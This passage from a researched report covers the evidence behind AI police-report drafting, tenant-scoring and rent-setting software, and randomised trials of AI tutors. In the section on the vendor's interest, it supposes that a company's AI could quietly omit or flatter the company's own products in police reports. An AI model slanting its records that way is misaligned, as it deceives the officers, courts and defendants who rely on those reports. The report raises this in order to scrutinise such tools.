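Axon reported from its own comparison that terminology and coherence were better and that completeness, neutrality and objectivity were similar, but none of these measures is accuracy. AI drafts could in principle fix some faults of ordinary reports, such as details that tired officers leave out, as Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) acknowledges. That benefit probably depends on the incident. In 2024 the Oklahoma City police used Draft One only for minor incidents without arrests, while Lafayette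 allowed it for any case, according to the Associated Press (2024). The police in Fort Collins found that it worked poorly in the noise of the city's bar district.

### What officers remember and write

Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police told the Associated Press that Draft One had written a better report than he could have, and a completely accurate one. The report included the colour of a car that suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing.

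That detail could help an investigation. But an officer who signs a report vouches that it matches his own recollection, and Gilmore did not remember the colour. A transcript is often better than memory for recording what happened, but if a report should also record what the officer knew and noticed, an AI draft can obscure this by adding facts from the recording. American courts judge whether a stop or a use of force was lawful partly by what the officer knew at that moment, so the added facts can make the officer's reasons look stronger than they were.

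Adams worries about how officers will testify months after filing an AI-drafted report. He argued on the RTI podcast that people remember what they write better than what they review. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who advises police on technology, said one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. Their concern rests on research into other kinds of writing and on their experience as police officers. Nobody has yet compared how well officers testify with and without AI drafts.

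Adams would let police keep the tools, but he suggests that officers first write an outline or dictate notes in their own words, then have the software turn those into prose, and then edit every sentence. This would protect their memory better but use up some of the time departments hope to save.

AI also changes how reports are written. The records supervisor at the police department in Campbell, California, warned staff by email that they might notice a significant difference in the format of reports. Adams and his co-authors found that AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, which is a drawback because jurors may have to understand them.

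### The record after signing

Draft One's first draft disappears once the officer pastes the text into another company's records system and closes the window, so nobody can tell which sentences the AI wrote. EFF (2025) found that Axon deliberately does not keep the draft. An Axon manager explained at a discussion of the product that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

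Draft One logs when an officer asks for a draft and when the officer signs the statement, but EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all the reports written with it. The police in Lafayette told EFF they could not produce one. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it requires a note about AI at the end of each report. A search for that note found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon itself tracks which reports use Draft One, and it exported the data for the police in Frederick, Colorado, when a journalist requested it.

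Another Axon executive compared the missing drafts to the earlier versions an officer deletes while typing in a word processor, which nobody has to keep. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has only one author, while a Draft One report combines text from the software and the officer. EFF has the better argument when an error comes to light, because the recording may show that a sentence is false, but without the draft nobody can tell whether the software or the officer wrote it. That could let an officer who lied blame the AI, and leave an honest officer unable to prove that the AI was at fault.

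Without the original drafts, departments also can't see how much each officer changes or which officers sign drafts untouched. They can't compare drafts with recordings to learn which incidents the software handles badly. The errors Axon plants in drafts could show how often officers read carefully, although an officer who spots an obvious one may still miss a subtle mistake. Axon told the Frederick police that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

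Keeping drafts takes some work. The Hertfordshire evaluators noted that officers in England have to disclose the first transcript and any amended version when a case goes to court, and expected at least three extra documents per case. That would reduce any time saved, but the defence could see what changed.

### The vendor's interest in the wording

Police reports often mention Tasers, cameras and drones that Axon made, so the company has a commercial interest in many of the events its software describes. Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that such a company could gain by having its AI leave out its products or describe them favourably.

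Stanley's main evidence is a training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, which sells licence plate readers. In it, the company advised police to leave the readers out of reports where possible, saying that mentioning them could teach offenders how to avoid them. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells its own AI report writer. Stanley argues that a company that once had to persuade officers to omit its product could now build the omission into the software.

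He doubts that any company does this yet, and nobody has produced evidence of it. He argues that vendors have a motive and an opportunity, and compares the situation to Volkswagen's use of hidden code to cheat on emissions tests. A buyer could check for such a bias by running recordings of Taser incidents through both Axon's product and a competitor's and comparing the descriptions. One test would not be enough, because a vendor can change its model or instructions at any time without telling the department. A contract could require the vendor to give notice of such changes and access to the instructions.

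### Prosecutors, state laws and cautious departments

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in 2024 that they would not accept police narratives written with AI. Their chief deputy, Daniel Clark, explained in a memo that EFF (2024) published that some errors are so small that an officer will miss them in review, even when signing under penalty of perjury. The office said it hoped to rely on such reports in the near future.

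The refusal gives police in the county a strong reason not to buy Draft One, since it saves no time if prosecutors reject the reports. It would also exclude a product that became more accurate than officers' own writing, unless the prosecutors reviewed the policy as evidence came in. Other prosecutors have been less strict. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney's office suggested that each report disclose the use of Draft One, but Campbell's police began using the product before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, warned police chiefs that AI errors could endanger cases and said she was writing a policy, the Daily Press reported in October 2026.

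Utah and California passed laws on AI-written reports in 2025. Utah's S.B. 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify its accuracy. California's S.B. 524, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and a signature, and departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. Disclosure lets lawyers and researchers find the reports, as the search in Palm Beach County showed, but they need the saved draft to see what the AI wrote. While the California bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it, so Axon had to change the product there or stop supplying it to Californian police.

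Neither law requires anyone to show that the reports are accurate or save time, so that is left to the departments. Kennewick has a subscription but has not used it. Its leaders first want to decide whether officers may use AI reports for arrests or only for less serious matters such as reported thefts. Ron Wiles, who heads the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police, thinks the software could be a useful tool, but only if officers take the time to check each report.

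Few departments have Manchester's capacity to test the software themselves. About three quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and little technical staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The Manchester researchers calculated that they needed about 700 reports to detect a saving of ten minutes. A department with 20 officers, writing at the same rate, would take roughly four times as long as Manchester to collect that many. Four such departments could pool their reports and finish in about the time Manchester took, using timestamps that their records systems may already store.

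## Tenant scores and rent-setting software in court

A police department that buys Draft One can compare a finished report with the recording, but a landlord who rejects an applicant over a low tenant score never finds out whether that person would have paid the rent. Applicants have sued SafeRent Solutions, a screening company, saying that its score misjudged them. Renters have also sued over software from RealPage that recommends how much rent to charge. They said the software had pushed up their rents, not that it had failed the landlords who bought it. The landlords are paying them about $360 million.

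### What a landlord sees

A tenant score is a number meant to predict how well an applicant will keep to a lease, above all by paying the rent. Screening companies commonly use criminal records, eviction records and credit history, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*. Software combines these records into the score, and the screening report may also recommend accepting or declining the applicant.

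The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group that helped to sue SafeRent, said the company did not disclose all the data behind its score or how it weighted them. Cohen Milstein, a law firm on the same side, said landlords cannot adjust the score.

Even a landlord who knew the formula would not know how often it was wrong, because landlords see when an accepted tenant falls behind with the rent but not when a rejected applicant would have paid. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would fall behind. The score rejects 200 people, including 50 of those 100. Among the 800 new tenants, 50 fall behind, which is 6.25% instead of 10%, so the landlord renews the subscription. But 150 of the 200 rejected applicants would have paid. The score is still much better than chance, since rejecting 200 people at random would have caught only about 20 of those who would fall behind.

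To count wrongful rejections, a landlord would have to accept some low-scoring applicants and see how many paid their rent. A screening company could count them more easily, because an applicant rejected by one of its customers may rent from another.

### Mary Louis and her voucher

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in a complex that Metropolitan Management Group ran. She had a housing voucher, a subsidy that a housing authority pays directly to the landlord. It covered 69% of the rent, and she had a record of paying on time, according to a summary of her claims in Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. SafeRent gave her a low score based heavily on credit history and debts unrelated to renting, and Metropolitan automatically rejected her.

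Cohen Milstein says that vouchers pay more than 73% of the rent on average and that SafeRent's score ignored them. On an apartment at $2,000 a month, Louis would have owed $620, and the housing authority would have paid the other $1,380 whatever her credit history. A landlord could justify some caution about her credit record, because a voucher does not pay for evicting a tenant who leaves her own share unpaid, but could not justify a score that treats her as though she owed the full $2,000.

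In May 2022 Louis, a second applicant named Monica Douglas and a local charity sued SafeRent and Metropolitan. Their main federal claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice falls harder on a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Under the test that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used since 2013, such a claim has three steps:

1. The applicants show that the practice causes disproportionate harm to a group the Fair Housing Act protects, such as Black renters.
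2. The company shows that it needs the practice for a legitimate purpose, such as choosing tenants who will pay.
3. The applicants show that another practice would serve that purpose with less harm.

Validation matters at the second step, because a company with no evidence that its score predicts rent payments has little to offer there. Christine Webber, one of Louis's lawyers, said that credit scores are "not accurate predictors of a successful tenancy", and she thought a voucher made them even less relevant. The case settled, so no court decided whether she was right.

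### Can applicants sue a company that is not the landlord?

Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent argued it should not be in the case, since it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords. The federal government took the applicants' side in January 2023. The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, for a prohibited reason, and it does not say that the ban covers only landlords. On 26 July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley held that the Act applied to SafeRent and let the claims against both companies go ahead, according to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*. At that stage she had to decide only whether the claims were plausible.

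A federal appeals court has since decided the other way in a case against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to live with her in a building run by the landlord WinnResidential. Winn used CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that checks criminal records, and turned him down. Its leasing staff gave her no reason and sent her to CoreLogic for the report, which she failed to get (*Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, 2023). Winn accepted her son only after she and a housing charity complained to the state's human rights commission.

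In February 2026, the appeals court ruled in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (Menashi, 2026) that Arroyo could not hold CoreLogic responsible because the company had not made the housing decision, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. The court placed responsibility on the landlord, whose staff had sent her to CoreLogic.

The ruling binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not those in Massachusetts. Lawyers may still argue that tenant scores differ from CrimSAFE, because a landlord using CrimSAFE chooses which offences count, whereas SafeRent decides what goes into its score. The less a landlord can adjust or inspect a score, the harder it is to say that the landlord alone made the decision.

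In a parallel employment case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applications, had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The case does not settle what the Fair Housing Act means, because the federal employment laws specifically name employers' agents.

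### A duty to validate

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Kelley gave final approval on 20 November 2024. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) covers only voucher holders who were denied housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent Score.

The settlement's limits on what SafeRent may sell matter more than the money. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for a voucher holder, or a recommendation to accept or decline based on such a score. A landlord who orders a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops another screening score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, Fortune reported.

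No federal law had required SafeRent to have its score validated before selling it. In April 2024 HUD (2024) published guidance for landlords and screening companies. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024), one of its six principles was to design and test complex models to comply with the Fair Housing Act. The guidance was only advice, but the settlement made similar advice an obligation for SafeRent. Kelley's court can enforce the agreement for five years from the date SafeRent confirms it has made the changes.

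The plaintiffs can refuse a tester they distrust, which also helps keep SafeRent from using a laboratory friendly to the company, as Evolv allegedly did. The evaluation still won't be fully independent if SafeRent pays the tester.

The duty binds only SafeRent, so its competitors can keep selling untested scores until someone sues them too. SafeRent can also keep scoring applicants who have no voucher.

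### Federal rules on unintended discrimination

Future lawsuits against other screening companies will fall under rules that HUD is trying to remove. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it also listed safeguards against abusive claims. HUD rewrote its 2013 rule in 2020 to add such safeguards, a court quickly struck down the new version, and HUD restored the old one in March 2023, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026).

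Despite that headline, HUD has not yet rescinded anything. On 14 January 2026 it proposed deleting the rule (HUD, 2026). Its supplement of 10 August (HUD, 2026) still described the deletion as a proposal and added a plan to remove similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive its money. No final rule is known to have followed.

Deleting HUD's rule would leave the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 decision in place, and the courts would work out the test for themselves, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Rejected applicants could still sue within two years. They can expect less help from the federal government, which now gives priority to intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) by the National Apartment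 Association, a landlords' trade group. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

HUD argues in its August supplement that disparate-impact liability makes organisations pay for studies of disparities they never intended and may not know about, and that the fear of being sued pushes them to take race into account. These studies do cost money, but a study may be the only way to discover that a tenant score wrongly rejects people. The remedy need not involve race either, since a score that counted vouchers would treat white and Black applicants with vouchers the same way.

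It is unclear whether HUD's 2024 guidance on tenant screening still stands. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published in April, announced the withdrawal of eight documents as of 17 September 2025, including guidance on digital housing advertisements issued the same day as the tenant-screening guidance. Williams's *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that HUD announced 13 more withdrawals in July, including its 2016 guidance on criminal records. Neither list includes the tenant-screening guidance. But HUD has said it will keep guidance only if, among other things, it reduces compliance burdens, and advice to test complex models does not reduce them.

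### RealPage and the competitors' data

RealPage's software recommends apartment rents to landlords. According to ProPublica, federal prosecutors said the software used confidential data that competing landlords shared, and that this reduced competition and raised rents.

For example, suppose two neighbouring buildings each have 100 apartments at $2,000 a month. If one landlord raises the rent to $2,100 and loses ten tenants to the other building, that landlord's monthly income falls from $200,000 to $189,000. If both raise the rent and lose only three tenants each, each collects $203,700. Neither landlord would risk the increase without expecting the other to follow. If both use the same software and it has their private figures, it can recommend the increase to both without the landlords speaking to each other.

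A careful landlord who piloted such software would have measured rental income, seen it rise and bought the product. The checks in the earlier cases, from calling references to running a randomised trial, all test whether a product does what its vendor promised the buyer, and this software would have passed them. The 194 tenants who stayed would each be paying $100 more a month and six apartments would stand empty, but neither would count as an error in the landlord's trial.

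National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reports the argument of RealPage's lawyer that the confidential data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. This is a fair point, because software that used only advertised rents would overestimate the market. But public data can be corrected for that without giving one landlord's software a competitor's current rents.

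RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The main terms, from the Justice Department and Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), are these:

- RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to work out rents.
- It may not train its models on leases that are still running, or build geographic models for any area smaller than a state.
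- It may not survey landlords for confidential market data, or host discussions among them about pricing strategy.
- It must accept a monitor whom the court appoints.
- It must cooperate in the government's case against landlords who used its software.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal in May 2026, although the summary under that headline calls the approval preliminary. RealPage can therefore keep selling rent-setting software, and it has promised to help the government against its own customers.

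### The buyers' bill

RealPage's customers have paid far more. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment companies in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a filing on 15 October 2026 recorded the court's approval of settlements with the landlords. The settlement fund holds $359,925,000, and anyone who rented in a building that used RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim a share until 29 January 2027. The settlement administrator's site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the companies that settled, all of which deny wrongdoing. They include Winn, the landlord that turned down Carmen Arroyo's son, but not RealPage.

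State and city cases have added smaller sums. Greystar, a large apartment manager, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Malone Méndez 2025, *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ*). The District of Columbia has won $1.4 million from two landlords (Brown 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*) and $9.3 million from another two (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). These settlements total $17.7 million, about a twentieth of the renters' fund. Greystar and the landlord LivCor have also settled with the federal government, and a judge approved Greystar's federal settlement in March 2026 (Fowler 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*).

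Renters had reason to sue the landlords, who had collected the rent. A landlord could have asked RealPage for an indemnity when signing the contract, but many buyers do not see a tool that raises their income as a legal risk.

### Do lawsuits make buyers careful?

The argument for making buyers liable is that landlords will check a product more carefully before using it if they may have to pay for the harm it causes. This works only if the expected payment exceeds the gain. If a product earns a landlord an extra $1 million and there is a one in four chance of having to pay for the harm, the payment must exceed $4 million for the landlord to expect a loss.

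The RealPage fund looks smaller when compared with seven years of rent. Over the 85 months the fund covers, an increase of $10 a month would total $850 per apartment, so the fund would repay that increase on about 423,000 apartments. The real overcharge, if there was one, is disputed. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at an average of $70 a month per affected apartment and at least $3.8 billion in 2023. That administration was suing RealPage at the time, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. Even if the true overcharge was a tenth of that estimate, the fund would repay only about one year of the seven.

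Some of the companies that paid settlements may have lost money on the software. Many of them manage buildings for other owners, usually for a few per cent of the rent. At 3%, a manager would have earned 30 cents from a $10 rent increase, and the owner would have kept the rest. Even a modest settlement could exceed everything such a manager gained from the software, which gives it good reason to question vendors more closely next time.

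A landlord who uses a bad tenant score faces much less risk. Rejecting a good applicant costs little when someone else wants the apartment, and an applicant who never hears of the score will not sue over it. Private fair-housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The alliance, which represents many of those groups, warns that the fall does not mean less discrimination, because federal funding cuts forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. HUD refused to share its figures, so the full total is not public.

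Small landlords face the least legal risk. In the RealPage case, the renters' lawyers sued the largest companies because those had the most tenants and the most money. A landlord with six apartments could not pay enough to cover the cost of a suit. The Fair Housing Act also exempts most buildings with up to four homes if the owner lives in one of them. Yet small landlords see only a few applicants a year, too few to discover that a tenant score is wrong.

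For people applying to these landlords, the company that sells the score is the only defendant worth suing. SafeRent's settlement changed what its customers could order, without anyone having to find and sue each of them. A screening company also has far more data to test a score with than a landlord does. Kelley's reading of the Act lets applicants sue the screening company, but the appeals court's ruling in the Arroyo case makes that much harder in three states.

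Suing the vendor can backfire if landlords who lose the score fall back on something worse. A landlord might set a minimum credit score, which would hurt many of the same applicants, or go by first impressions. It is not known whether voucher holders have found homes more easily since SafeRent stopped scoring them. Fair-housing groups could find out by sending landlords pairs of test applicants who are alike except that one has a voucher. HUD has withdrawn a 2024 memorandum on testing for this kind of discrimination.

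## Randomised trials of AI tutors

AI tutors are chatbots that explain a topic, give hints and set practice problems. They can be validated better than most products in this market because a school can give every pupil the same maths test, whereas a landlord never learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. Researchers reported three large trials of AI tutors in 2026, with mixed results.

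### Why chance should decide who gets the product

In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week on it did better in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains that this cannot show Goblins caused the gain, because pupils who practise more may be keener on maths and might have scored just as well without it.

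A randomised trial deals with this by drawing lots to decide who gets the product, so keen pupils and good teachers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference between the groups comes either from the product or from luck in the draw, and statisticians can work out how large a difference luck alone would usually produce. Luck matters less as the number of draws grows. A trial that draws lots for 48 classes has 48 draws, however many pupils are in them, because pupils in one class share a teacher.

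Tests use different scales, so researchers report the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Suppose pupils average 60 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 10, so usually about two thirds of them score between 50 and 70. A tutor that raises the average by 2.6 marks has an effect size of 0.26, which would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to above 60% of it.

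Vendors and journalists often convert effect sizes into months of learning, but these conversions are much less reliable than the effect sizes themselves. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the Goblins study, equated 0.11 standard deviations with three extra months. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, a researcher equated 0.15 with six to nine months but warned that it was hard to be precise. Google equated 0.258 with 1.2 to 1.7 years, which would be about seven months at Accelerate's rate.

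### Gemini in Sierra Leone

That gain comes from a trial in 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, between October and December 2025, described in *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026). Google and Fab AI, an organisation that promotes educational technology for disadvantaged learners, enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over from 48 maths classes. They randomly chose half the classes within each school and year group. In two of the four weekly lessons, these classes used Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that guides pupils with questions and rarely gives answers. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

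The researchers asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15 hours. The chosen classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, but the plausible range ran from almost nothing (0.03) to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The researchers' estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

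Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and Google helped to design and analyse it, so it was not an independent evaluation. The researchers did publish their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of trials, which makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the results. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the partners placed a monitor in every school to charge the tablets and fix faults, and a district that buys a chatbot would have to pay for that help itself.

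### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested a tutor in conditions closer to those of an ordinary American school. Their trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website. Its chatbot, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints but not answers. The other grades carried on with teacher-led practice and, in most schools, other maths software.

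Pupils in the chosen grades did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without a chatbot imply about the same gain per hour of practice. The trial had no group that used the website without Khanmigo, so it cannot directly separate the chatbot's effect from the website's, but the chatbot appears to have added little, judging by the message logs. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the chatbot could already be a good tutor for a motivated student, but that most students did not use it that way.

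The purchase may still be good value. The software costs about $15 per pupil a year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, roughly four times the software's gain, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil. A district that already runs the sessions could get a small gain for very little money. This supports structured practice much more strongly than it supports paying extra for a chatbot.

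This trial comes closest of the three to an independent evaluation. A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, funded it. Khan Academy supplied usage data and advice about its platform. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, welcomed the study as independent research and wrote that the number he wanted "to anchor on" was 0.14, the estimated gain from a full year of active participation. The estimate is legitimate, but it is about twice what the researchers measured across all the pupils in the chosen grades, some of whom had caught up and left the sessions. A buyer who read only Khan's post could therefore expect too much.

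### A course tutor in Maryland

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that answers students' questions from their course materials. Before giving it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers at the university to test it. In a trial of 30 instructors and 2,379 students in autumn 2025, they randomly chose half the instructors to add the tutor to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compares sections of the same course and reports final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. Across all courses the gap was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online quizzes and discussions.

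A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take a middling student to about the 36th percentile. But Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only about 15% of students with access used the tutor at all. If the tutor harmed only those who used it, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. About 40% of them used it for a single session. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such a large effect from so little use is not believable.

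The tutor could have harmed students who never opened it if instructors relied on it and gave less help themselves. Chance could also explain much of the gap. Final grades depend partly on how strictly each instructor marks, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could shift the average. The evidence that the tutor was little used is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

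The university evaluated its own product, and Rice co-wrote the paper. Both would normally be reasons for suspicion, but the result went against the university's interest. Rice told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university is still holding the tutor back. It decided this before most of its students had the product, which Los Angeles failed to do with Ed.

### Why a district cannot borrow a result

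The three trials differed in almost everything that could affect learning, starting with how much students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone the teacher made it part of the lesson. In Tennessee students had to do the practice but could choose whether to ask the chatbot for help, and in Maryland they could ignore the tutor. Use is often low when it is left to pupils. Barshay describes an old rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers intend. In another study, reported by LA School Report, pupils were supposed to use an AI tutor for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and about five in another.

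The way a tutor answers also matters. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. Students given a version limited to hints did not do worse. In Maryland the tutor gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of the term. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, the opposite of Maryland's result. In that trial, instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and students mostly sat supervised exams on paper.

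Each result also depends on what the comparison group was doing, because a product can look better when the alternative is worse. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, the classes without Gemini had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, most of the comparison pupils already had some maths software.

The size of a standard deviation also varies from place to place. A gain of three marks is 0.3 standard deviations in a school where the standard deviation is 10 marks, and 0.2 where it is 15. Oreopoulos and Low used the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools, including those who had never needed remedial maths. The spread among the remedial pupils alone was probably narrower, so using it would probably have made the same gain larger in standard deviations.

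A district with pupils, timetables and staff similar to Hamilton County's could take the Tennessee trial as a reasonable forecast, but it would still need to check whether its own pupils used the tutor. The Sierra Leone trial is a poor guide for an American district, although its headline figure is the one a salesperson would probably quote.

There are few other trials. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Stanford University researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts five new studies of AI for pupils in American schools, where the March review had none, and warns against generalising from them. Pupils tended to learn more when AI explained or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither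 use always helped.

A buyer who reads summaries instead of individual studies may do worse. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of other studies of AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed. Individual trials are more encouraging. The economist David Deming had argued in January that AI makes it too tempting to skip the effort of learning, but he found some cause for optimism after reading more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials (*The education of an AI skeptic*, 2026).

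### Are trials too slow?

Vendors can reply that products change faster than researchers can test them, and all three trials support this. Google replaced the Gemini model six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo in January 2026 so that its chat window opened by itself, then redesigned it again after the trial ended. Liu and colleagues published their results on GPT-4o about ten months after the term they studied ended. By the time a school board reads a trial, the vendor may no longer sell the version tested, so a board that waits for evidence on the current version may never buy anything. The vendor can also dismiss a bad result as out of date while still quoting a good one.

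Shorter trials answer part of the objection. Google and Fab AI published seven months after their first lesson, and they argue that schools need answers that quickly. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an even quicker, single-session experiment in the Tennessee district. A chatbot helped pupils correct their mistakes, and the researchers tested what pupils remembered a week later. The most encouraging results came when pupils also had to keep practising until they had mastered a skill.

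But a short trial cannot show whether pupils lose interest after a term, and can easily miss small effects. The number of classes a trial needs rises with the square of the precision required. The Sierra Leone trial, with 48 classes, could only just distinguish a gain of 0.26 from chance. Detecting a gain of 0.065, about the size of Tennessee's, would take 16 times as many classes, or 768, with the same design. Oreopoulos and Low needed fewer classes because they collected five terms of results.

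A district can avoid the delay by building the trial into the rollout. Few districts can start every school on the same day, so they can choose by lottery which schools go first and compare them with those still waiting. A lottery is also a fair way to share out a scarce product. If the district uses a test that pupils already take, as Oreopoulos and Low did, the trial costs little more than the rollout itself. A district with too few schools for a trial, such as one with two, could pool its results with other districts or run a small pilot. The pilot would show whether pupils use the tutor, but probably not whether they learn from it.

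Vendors can run trials inside the product too. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which every student had the same AI tutor and the researchers varied only how it chose the next problem. Students whose problems matched their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. A company could repeat this kind of test with each new version.

Retesting an AI tutor after a major change need not require another two-year trial. *StudentBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned students to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutoring, then compared their gains on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Researchers could add a new model to a test like this soon after its release. However, most of the students were aged 18 to 23, so a good score would not show that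 a 12-year-old who is behind in maths would ask for help.

Pupils' habits of asking for help also change more slowly than the software. A cleverer model is no use to a pupil who doesn't write to it, so the Tennessee finding on low use probably applies to later versions that work the same way. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils sent messages after the chat window began opening by itself. Khan Academy's later redesign, which starts the chatbot automatically during practice, might do better, which is a good reason to run another trial.

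### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

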